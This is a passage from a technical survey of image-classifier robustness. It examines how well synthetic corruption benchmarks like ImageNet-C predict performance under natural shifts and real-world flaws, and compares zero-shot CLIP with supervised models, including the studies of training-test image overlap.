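Training a network on one kind of noise often protects it against other kinds. A benchmark with three kinds of noise and one colour change therefore mostly measures robustness to noise. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) try to remove this duplication from benchmarks.

They measure it with the overlapping score, which compares three networks of the same architecture. The standard network trains only on clean images, network $m_1$ trains on images with corruption $c_1$, and network $m_2$ trains on images with corruption $c_2$. Let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy of network $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The score is

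$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}.$$

The first fraction is how much training on $c_1$ helps under $c_2$, divided by how much training on $c_2$ itself helps. The second fraction is the same with the corruptions swapped. A score of 1 means training on either corruption protects against the other as well as direct training would, and a score of 0 means training on one does not help against the other.

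Suppose the standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy under noise and 50% under blur. Training on noise raises these figures to 90% and 60%, and training on blur raises them to 45% and 90%. The first fraction is then 10/40 and the second is 5/50, so the score is 0.175, which means the two corruptions overlap only slightly.

Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair among 40 corruptions, using ResNet-18 networks and 100 ImageNet classes. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group corruptions with similar lists of scores. They increased the number of groups until the average correlation between lists in the same group passed 0.5, which took six groups. Five have an obvious meaning: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture whose members overlap much less. These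 groups are based on how corruptions affect a network, whereas ImageNet-C's four families are based mainly on where corruptions come from, such as the weather.

To check the categories, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet models lost under each corruption. Six were ordinary models, and the other 15 had some change in training or architecture meant to improve robustness. The models' losses on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different categories. A model's score on one blur therefore predicts its score on another blur fairly well, but barely predicts its score on colour distortions.

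### Broader sets of corruptions

Laugros and colleagues then built small benchmarks by randomly choosing a number of categories and the same number of corruptions from each. They made 1,000 benchmarks for each combination of category count and corruption count. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation, across the 21 models, between the accuracy lost on it and the accuracy lost on a natural test set. The table gives the average correlations. In the column headings, "2 × 3" means two categories with three corruptions each. The last column gives the correlations for the existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, with the lower one first.

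| Natural test set | 2 × 3 | 3 × 2 | 6 × 1 | 4 × 3 | 6 × 2 | 6 × 3 | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.56–0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.44–0.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.51–0.64 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81–0.82 |
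| ImageNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.70 |

The benchmarks in the first three columns all have six corruptions. Spreading these over more categories raises the mean correlation from 0.67 to 0.72. With twelve corruptions, the mean rises from 0.72 for four categories to 0.74 for six. When Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions so that some categories had more members than others, the mean fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as the imbalance grew.

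The largest balanced sets predict losses on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch better than the existing benchmarks do. Both predict losses on ObjectNet about equally well, and the existing benchmarks are clearly better on ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues do not explain the ImageNetV2 exception.

These improvements are small for a sample of 21 models. A correlation of 0.7 across 21 independent models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.87. Comparisons between columns are more reliable because every column uses the same models, but a different set of models could still change the order of benchmarks that differ by a few hundredths.

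### Why the correlations are so much higher than 0.24

All the correlations in the table are above 0.4, and most are about 0.7. One reason they are this high is that Laugros and colleagues use the raw loss of accuracy, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under the shift. The 204-model comparison used effective robustness, which subtracts the accuracy under the shift that a model's clean accuracy predicts.

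Raw accuracy losses on two shifts can be correlated across models even if no model has any special robustness. For example, two ordinary models might have clean accuracies of 62.4% and 84.2%. A shift that halves the odds of a correct answer lowers their accuracies by 17.0 and 11.5 points, respectively. A harsher shift that divides the odds by five lowers them by 37.5 and 32.6 points. The weaker model loses more both times only because its clean accuracy is lower.

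Laugros and colleagues note that raw losses are comparable only between models of similar clean accuracy. They state that their experiments meet this condition, but published accuracies suggest otherwise. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) lists results for 100 models, nine of which match or nearly match models among the 21.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Raw loss (points) |
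|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.2 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 33.1 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.6 | 36.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.5 | 41.1 | 35.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.9 | 23.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, AdvProp | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 29.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 46.1 | 32.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram images | 84.2 | 60.5 | 23.7 |

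The models' clean accuracy varies by about 22 points, so it is hard to call comparable. The raw loss of accuracy under corruption can also mislead. It makes the adversarially trained ResNet-50 look more robust than the ordinary one, although the ordinary one classifies more corrupted images correctly. It also makes DeepAugment look as robust as the Instagram model, which is almost 8 points more accurate on corrupted images.

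Unequal clean accuracy may not be the whole explanation, because the correlation between clean accuracy and raw loss across these nine models is only about −0.37. The choice of models probably matters too. The 204-model correlation leaves out ordinary models, while the set of 21 includes six. The 21 also include networks pretrained on very large image collections, which tend to do well on every test set. In so small a sample, one or two such networks can raise all the correlations.

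The balanced selections are therefore reasonable evidence that a varied benchmark is better than a repetitive one. But they do not overturn the weak result for effective robustness, because Laugros and colleagues did not redo their calculation to account for clean accuracy.

### Real blur

A fairer test of a blur corruption is to compare it with real blur, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes, called Real Blurry Images. They then compared ten models' errors on these photographs with the same models' errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs.

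| Model and training | Clean error (%) | Mean error on synthetic blurs (%) | Error on real blurry photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, self-attention layers | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50, artwork styles | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
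| ResNet-50, AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

The models rank in nearly the same order on both kinds of blur. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.87, and it rises to 0.94 without the adversarially trained model, whose errors are far higher than the others'. General accuracy cannot explain this agreement, because among those nine models clean error has a correlation of only 0.25 with error on real blur, and the best model on real blur has a slightly higher clean error than the ordinary ResNet-50.

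But the gains are much smaller on real photographs. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on synthetic blur by 20 points and the error on real blur by 7. None of the ten models is zero-shot. Each error rate also has a standard error of about 1.6 points because there are only 1,000 photographs, so the order of the models in the middle of the table is uncertain.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real-world robustness in general, but a test of blur cannot support so general a claim. Their own results on clothing photographs also count against it. In DeepFashion Remixed, the test photographs differ from the training photographs in garment size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 77.6 to 55.1 in mean average precision, a score for images with several labels. Neither AugMix nor DeepAugment reduced the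 drop; the score fell from 80.4 to 57.3 with AugMix and from 79.7 to 56.3 with DeepAugment.

### Real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues ran a similar comparison for driving scenes in snow, fog and darkness. Their segmentation models assign each pixel to a class such as road, car or person. They scored the models by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by the area covered by either, then averages over classes.

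All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather, mostly in Germany. Agnihotri and colleagues tested them on Cityscapes images with the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at severity level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They also tested the models on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. Because the scenes are similar, most of the shift from Cityscapes to ACDC comes from the lighting and weather.

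| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow predicts performance in real snow well, although the two look different to a person. Synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog poorly, perhaps because it ignores distance, which matters a lot on a long street. The frost corruption predicts it better, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably indicate which real conditions it predicts. Brightness is a weak predictor of performance at night, which is less surprising because the corruption makes pictures lighter and night makes them darker.

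Agnihotri and colleagues argue from the correlation of 0.759 that synthetic corruptions can replace real bad-weather photographs when comparing models. That correlation leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained and does not control for how well each model segments ordinary images. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study of 76 segmentation models from the same group, reaches the same conclusion. It also finds some correlation between models' scores on ordinary images and their worst scores under corruption, so the link between synthetic and real results probably reflects, in part, how good each model is overall. The models Agnihotri and colleagues tested were all trained on labelled street scenes, so none was zero-shot.

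### Photographs taken by blind people

Everyday photographs often have several flaws at once, rather than a single, well-defined one such as blur or snow. Pictures taken by blind people are a good source of such images because the photographers cannot check the results. Users of the VizWiz mobile app send photographs to remote helpers, who describe them. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) collected quality labels for about 39,000 of these pictures. Bafghi and Gurari built the VizWiz-Classification test set by selecting 8,900 that show at least one of 200 ImageNet classes and having three crowd workers check the classes in each.

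A photograph counts as flawed if at least two of five workers reported the same problem, such as blur or poor framing. It counts as clean if at least two reported no flaw. A photograph can meet both criteria, and the published counts imply that about 2,000 do. This overlap reduces the contrast between the groups.

Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 models, none of them zero-shot, on these photographs. On average, accuracy was 10.3 points lower on flawed photographs than on clean ones. The drop was 5.3 points for dark photographs, 6 for blurred, 7.5 for badly framed, 11.1 for overexposed, 14.6 for rotated and 17.5 for those with something in front of the object. The last figure comes from only 169 photographs. ImageNet-C doesn't include rotation or obstruction, the two most harmful flaws.

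Quality flaws account for only part of the difficulty. The models' accuracy was 41.9 points lower on the flawed photographs than on ImageNet, and 31.6 points lower on the clean ones. Some of the loss on clean photographs may come from the different mix of classes, and some from the rooms, objects and clutter in the pictures.

Bafghi and Gurari compared ImageNet-C scores with accuracy on the flawed photographs for 90 of the models. The fitted line had a slope of 0.56, so a model that scores 10 points higher on ImageNet-C typically scores about 5.6 points higher on the photographs. The slope was 0.42 for blur alone and 0.69 for brightness. Because these slopes include the effect of general accuracy, models that differ mainly in their training provide a clearer comparison.

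| Model | ImageNet-C (%) | VizWiz, clean (%) | VizWiz, flawed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 37.1 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 48.3 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 52.9 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 56.7 | 44.5 | 34.1 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.1 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 8.0 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together greatly improve ResNet-50's performance on ImageNet-C, but they lower its accuracy on flawed photographs by 3 points and barely change the accuracy gap between clean and flawed photographs. The larger ResNet-152 scores lower on ImageNet-C than any of the augmented models but does much better on VizWiz.

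The ordinary ResNet-50 may be an unusually strong baseline. Three ResNet-50 models with anti-aliasing, a small change to how the network shrinks its internal images, have similar clean accuracy and score 33.4% to 35.2% on the flawed photographs. The augmented models score about the same as these three or slightly better. Across the twelve listed ResNet-50 models with clean accuracies between 74.6% and 77.5%, ImageNet-C accuracy and accuracy on flawed photographs have a correlation of 0.23, or 0.49 without the ordinary model. Twelve models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the link is clearly weaker than the one for real blur.

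The mixture of flaws in the photographs probably explains much of this. Poor framing affects 3,755 of them and blur only 2,528, so a model that handles real blur better could still gain little overall. Bafghi and Gurari suggest that robustness methods have become too closely fitted to synthetic corruptions. The models that did better than their ImageNet accuracy would predict were mainly those trained on more data, which beat the prediction by 3.7 points on average.

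*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 CLIP models zero-shot on VizWiz-Classification and on ORBIT, a collection of videos that 67 blind or low-vision people took of their own belongings. It also tested them on two sets of ordinary web images, MS-COCO and Open Images. To keep the comparison fair, the models chose among the same number of randomly drawn classes for each dataset.

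Zero-shot accuracy was 15 points lower on the photographs and videos taken by blind and low-vision people. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for a very large model trained on LAION-2B to 22.8 for a small model with less training data. Massiceti and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each image flaw changes the chance of a correct answer when the other flaws stay the same. Hidden objects and poor lighting particularly reduced that chance.

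The subjects of the pictures also mattered. In ORBIT videos that show one object alone, the models recognised 58.9% of everyday objects but only 41.8% of objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes. In cluttered scenes, these figures fell to 50.9% and 25.8%. The 15-point gap therefore reflects both image quality and content. Massiceti and colleagues did not compare this gap with the models' scores on synthetic corruptions. Their results show that real flaws affect zero-shot models, but not whether a corruption test would have predicted the size of the effect.

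### Camera settings and lighting

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues displayed 2,000 photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen. Between shots they switched the room lights on or off and changed the camera's sensor sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. It lies between synthetic and natural shifts because a real camera produced the damage, but the scene is an existing picture on a flat screen.

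Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each version on ImageNet, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES, using images of the same classes.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| With colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
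| Cropping, resizing and flipping; half the images from ImageNet-ES | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of these together | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Each kind of training helps mainly with the kind of image damage it covers. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix raises scores by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lowers them by 1.3 on ImageNet-ES. Training on real captures raises scores by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and by less than one point on ImageNet-C.

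This training was light, however, using only 1,000 original photographs. By contrast, Baek and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 fully trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached 61.4% over all the manual camera settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary one. They list the stronger model as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so the extra data may explain some of the gain. It remains unclear from these experiments whether better ImageNet-C scores bring better accuracy under real camera settings.

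With automatic exposure, which aims for pictures that look good to people, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 32.2%, well below its average over the manual settings. The best manual setting raised this to 80.1%. Some pictures from the best settings were so pale that people struggled to see what they showed, while some from the worst settings were easier to interpret. A severity scale based on human judgement could therefore put camera settings in the wrong order for a classifier.

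Baek and colleagues' comparison includes OpenCLIP encoders, but they do not present those results as zero-shot. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests zero-shot CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder. The model classified 87.6% of the original Tiny-ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 49.0% of the automatic-exposure captures in ImageNet-ES. It reached 37.7% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a harder set described in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), which uses printed pictures instead of a screen and six lighting conditions instead of two.

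Changing the camera settings recovered much of the lost accuracy. Im and colleagues took 27 captures of each scene and kept the one on which a CLIP-based model was most confident. This raised zero-shot accuracy to 82.5% on ImageNet-ES and 61.1% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse.

Digital changes to the finished pictures had no such effect. Im and colleagues tested seven methods that adapt CLIP to each test image without labels, and gave them extra copies of the automatic-exposure captures with altered hue, saturation and brightness. The copies lowered the accuracy of all seven methods by 0.3 to 8.1 points on ImageNet-ES, and changed it by less than one point on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. Brightening a stored picture cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption starts from a well-exposed photograph, so it does not reproduce that loss.

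## Zero-shot CLIP against supervised models on both kinds of shift

When OpenAI's researchers introduced CLIP in 2021, they reported that zero-shot CLIP models close up to 75% of the robustness gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on natural test sets. If an ordinary model lost 40 points on the natural sets, a CLIP model that closed 75% of the gap would lose 10. The researchers averaged accuracy over seven sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and the two collections of video frames that Taori and colleagues had used. All seven are natural shifts, so the claim does not cover corruptions.

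OpenAI's researchers also fitted a linear probe to the best model's image features, using ImageNet's labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the natural sets fell slightly, and most of the effective robustness disappeared. Accuracy improved on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. Training on ImageNet can raise a model's ImageNet score without helping much elsewhere, which complicates comparisons between zero-shot and supervised models.

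### The RoZ benchmark

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on both kinds of shift in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. Their benchmark, RoZ (Robustness on Zero-shot), includes the same seven natural test sets and three synthetic ones: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and Stylized ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet images repainted by a program in artistic styles. They tested six of OpenAI's CLIP models with different image encoders. Four of these models have a supervised counterpart with the same type of encoder.

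Each cell below gives the supervised model's accuracy first and zero-shot CLIP's second, in per cent.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 / 59.9 | 76.2 / 62.3 | 78.7 / 63.4 | 84.2 / 66.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7 / 52.6 | 64.3 / 56.1 | 71.2 / 55.7 | 74.1 / 62.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1 / 60.5 | 37.7 / 68.0 | 44.7 / 69.3 | 50.9 / 77.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2 / 35.5 | 25.2 / 41.1 | 32.6 / 42.4 | 38.1 / 48.5 |
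| ObjectNet | 35.8 / 39.8 | 32.6 / 44.2 | 43.8 / 43.6 | 51.1 / 53.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8 / 22.8 | 2.7 / 29.4 | 33.6 / 31.4 | 50.6 / 49.4 |
| YTBB-Robust | 50.1 / 56.7 | 53.1 / 61.8 | 63.6 / 61.0 | 64.8 / 64.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 60.1 / 64.9 | 62.8 / 71.3 | 77.7 / 74.0 | 81.8 / 80.3 |

The renditions in ImageNet-R show the largest contrast. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scores 59.85% on ImageNet and 60.51% on ImageNet-R, while the supervised ResNet-50 scores 76.13% and 35.05%. The scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which makes it easier. An ordinary ResNet-50 is about 92% accurate on photographs of those 200 classes, so it loses about 57 points on renditions. CLIP's accuracy on the same photographs is probably also well above 60%, in which case it loses some accuracy on renditions too, despite its similar scores on the two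 benchmarks.

In Wang and colleagues' results, CLIP with either ResNet beats its supervised counterpart on every natural set except ImageNetV2. They write that this is true of CLIP in general, but CLIP trails on five of the seven sets with ViT-B/32 and on four with ViT-B/16. Averaged over all seven, CLIP leads by 9.4 and 13.3 points with the ResNets and by 1.5 and 3.5 points with the vision transformers. Without ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, both transformer versions of CLIP would trail their supervised counterparts on average.

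Part of the ResNet lead comes from ImageNet-A, where the supervised ResNet-50 scores close to zero by design.

### Accuracy under corruption

The supervised model is more accurate than CLIP in 59 of the 60 combinations of encoder and ImageNet-C corruption. The exception is snow with ViT-B/32.

But CLIP is also 15 to 17 points less accurate on clean images, so its lower scores may have little to do with corruption. We can roughly allow for this by converting each accuracy into the odds of a correct answer and comparing the factor by which corruption reduces those odds. This seems to work reasonably well, since corruption divides the odds by about 5 for both AlexNet and the supervised ResNet-50, even though their clean accuracies differ by about 20 points.

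Each cell in the table lists the supervised model first and CLIP second. The third column of figures is calculated from the first two, and a lower number means a smaller loss. The last column is the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P, where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Odds divided by | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 / 59.9 | 39.2 / 26.7 | 5.0 / 4.1 | 57.9 / 113.7 |
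| ResNet-101 | 77.4 / 62.3 | 44.1 / 32.1 | 4.3 / 3.5 | 53.0 / 98.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 / 63.4 | 50.8 / 40.3 | 3.6 / 2.6 | 39.6 / 74.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 / 68.4 | 60.1 / 43.9 | 3.5 / 2.8 | 33.2 / 64.9 |

(Two clean accuracies differ by one or two points from those in the previous table because the published tables disagree. For the supervised ViT-B/32, the published mean flip rate is 35.3, but its ten individual flip rates average 39.6.)

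CLIP is 10 to 16 points less accurate than the supervised models on ImageNet-C, but its odds fall by a smaller factor in every pair. CLIP with ViT-B/16 also loses less accuracy than a weaker supervised model, the ResNet-18 that Bafghi and Gurari tested, which scores 69.8% on clean images and 33.1% on ImageNet-C. CLIP is slightly less accurate than this ResNet-18 on clean images but almost 11 points more accurate on corrupted ones. However, CLIP's encoder is larger and of a newer type, which may account for some of the difference.

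Other calculations are less favourable to CLIP. CLIP with ResNet-50 keeps 45% of its clean accuracy under corruption, compared with 51% for the supervised ResNet-50. But CLIP loses fewer percentage points, 33 against 37. Which model looks more robust depends on the measure, which suggests that neither is much more robust than the other after accounting for clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is not robust to synthetic shifts, but they also find its effective robustness comparable to that of the supervised models. Its relative robustness, meaning its accuracy under the shift minus the supervised model's, falls considerably. On ImageNet-C, this difference mostly reflects CLIP's lower clean accuracy. The difference still matters to someone sorting blurred photographs into ImageNet's classes, because the supervised model will get more of them right.

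ImageNet-P, which measures how often predictions change between similar frames, provides stronger evidence against CLIP's robustness. CLIP with ResNet-50 changes its prediction more often than AlexNet, although AlexNet is about 3 points less accurate on clean images. With ResNet-101, CLIP is about as unstable as AlexNet despite being nearly 6 points more accurate. Low clean accuracy therefore cannot fully explain CLIP's instability. One possible cause is that many ImageNet classes, such as related dog breeds, have similar descriptions, so the top class may often score only slightly higher than the next.

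CLIP with ViT-B/16 scores 25.8% on Stylized ImageNet, compared with 36.4% for the supervised model, but leads it by 27 points on ImageNet-R. Both sets contain artistic images, but people made the renditions in ImageNet-R, while a program repainted the photographs in Stylized ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does worse on synthetic shifts because its training data lacks such images. That may well be true of repainted photographs, but it is less obvious for blurred and compressed images, which are common on the web.

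### The supervised models' training data

Wang and colleagues say the supervised models were trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet set, but do not name the exact vision transformers or say whether these had been pretrained on anything else. Published results suggest they had. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) compares two versions of ViT-B/16, one pretrained on the 1,000-class set and one on the much larger ImageNet-21k.

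| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on the 1,000-class set | 8.6 | 28.2 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 21.7 | 41.8 |
| The model in RoZ | 50.6 | 50.9 |

The RoZ model far outperforms the one pretrained on the smaller set and also beats the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The main reason is more likely to be extra pretraining data than a better training recipe, though the recipe could explain some of the lead.

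Extra data would also help on corrupted images. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that vision transformers trained on a small dataset are less robust than ResNets of similar size. Most become more robust after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and those pretrained on the larger JFT-300M withstand most ImageNet-C corruptions better than ResNets.

The vision transformer pairs probably compare CLIP with models trained on additional images as well as ImageNet's labels, so the ResNet pairs are a cleaner comparison between CLIP and ordinary ImageNet training. In the ResNet pairs, CLIP is about 12 points less accurate on ImageNet-C but much more accurate on most natural-shift datasets.

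Models pretrained on web data can score well on corruptions. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) compares ViT-B/16 models pretrained on different datasets and then trained on ImageNet. The model pretrained on LAION-2B has the highest average robustness over eight shifts, including ImageNet-C. However, it is no longer a zero-shot model, and a high average does not guarantee a high score on ImageNet-C.

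### Why CLIP does better on natural shifts

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, any of which might explain its results on natural shifts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five: the number of training images, their source, captions in training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption. They ruled out the number of images because earlier experiments had shown that it does not change effective robustness.

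To test the effect of captions, researchers traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained a CLIP model on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. On most natural test sets, both kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the test set, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models. Giving the new CLIP model OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

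A second experiment used the images in YFCC-15M but very little of their caption text. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the images alone and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under natural shifts. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

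Neither prompts nor the contrastive loss explained the gains. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell substantially, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet images with a contrastive loss had little or no effective robustness. Wang and colleagues also found that prompts mattered little. When they used ImageNet's labelled training images to search for better prompts, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 version of CLIP rose only from 26.7% to 27.5% on ImageNet-C and hardly changed on ImageNet-R.

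Fang and colleagues conclude that the source of the training images is the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that language helps mostly by making it easier to assemble a diverse collection of images. They tested only natural shifts, so this conclusion may not apply to corruptions. They also don't identify which properties of the web images help.

### Near-copies of the test images

CLIP's training data may contain the test images or very similar pictures. OpenAI's researchers checked 35 datasets for such overlap and found a median overlap of 2.2%. It rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest gain they detected was 0.6 points.

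Wang and colleagues object that this analysis assumes the overlapping images are otherwise like the rest of the test set. They used the image encoder of a CLIP model to compare test images with YFCC100M, a public collection that supplied part of CLIP's training data. They then removed test images above a similarity threshold and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, so they suggest that data overlap explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

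This is weak evidence for that explanation. ImageNetV2 is the only natural set on which CLIP trails its supervised counterpart in all four pairs, so overlap there cannot explain CLIP's gains on the other sets. ImageNetV2 and YFCC100M both come from Flickr, so some similarity is likely. The removed photographs may also have been easy, such as clear pictures of common objects. Removing them would then have lowered accuracy even if CLIP had never trained on similar images.

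A more direct test is to remove the similar images from the training data and retrain the model. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) had already done this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of the public LAION-400M collection. They had reason to suspect that similarity mattered, because a CLIP model classified about 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate. LAION-400M also contained near-duplicates of 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with only 18 in ImageNet's training set.

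They measured similarity $s$ by the cosine similarity of two images' embeddings. They kept a LAION image $x$ only if, for every image $t$ in the chosen test set,

$$s(x,t) \le \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(z,t),$$

where $z$ ranges over ImageNet's training images. After this pruning, no LAION image was closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet image was. They added the ImageNet images to the training data, so that the nearest match was equally close in both collections, and trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version.

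| Training data | LAION images removed | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 59.7 | 44.0 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 44.1 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Pruned for ImageNetV2 | 0.3 million | 68.8 | 50.5 | 72.6 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
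| Pruned for six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 58.6 | 44.4 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowers sketch accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so roughly 85% of CLIP's advantage remains. Pruning for ImageNetV2 has almost no effect on ImageNetV2 accuracy, which also counts against the overlap explanation in RoZ. OpenAI's training data is private and may contain more copies than LAION, but high accuracy on these test sets doesn't require close copies.

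### Renditions in the training data

Pruning removed the sketches most like those in the test set, but millions of other drawings and paintings remained, so a model could still learn what sketches look like in general. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned set were renditions.

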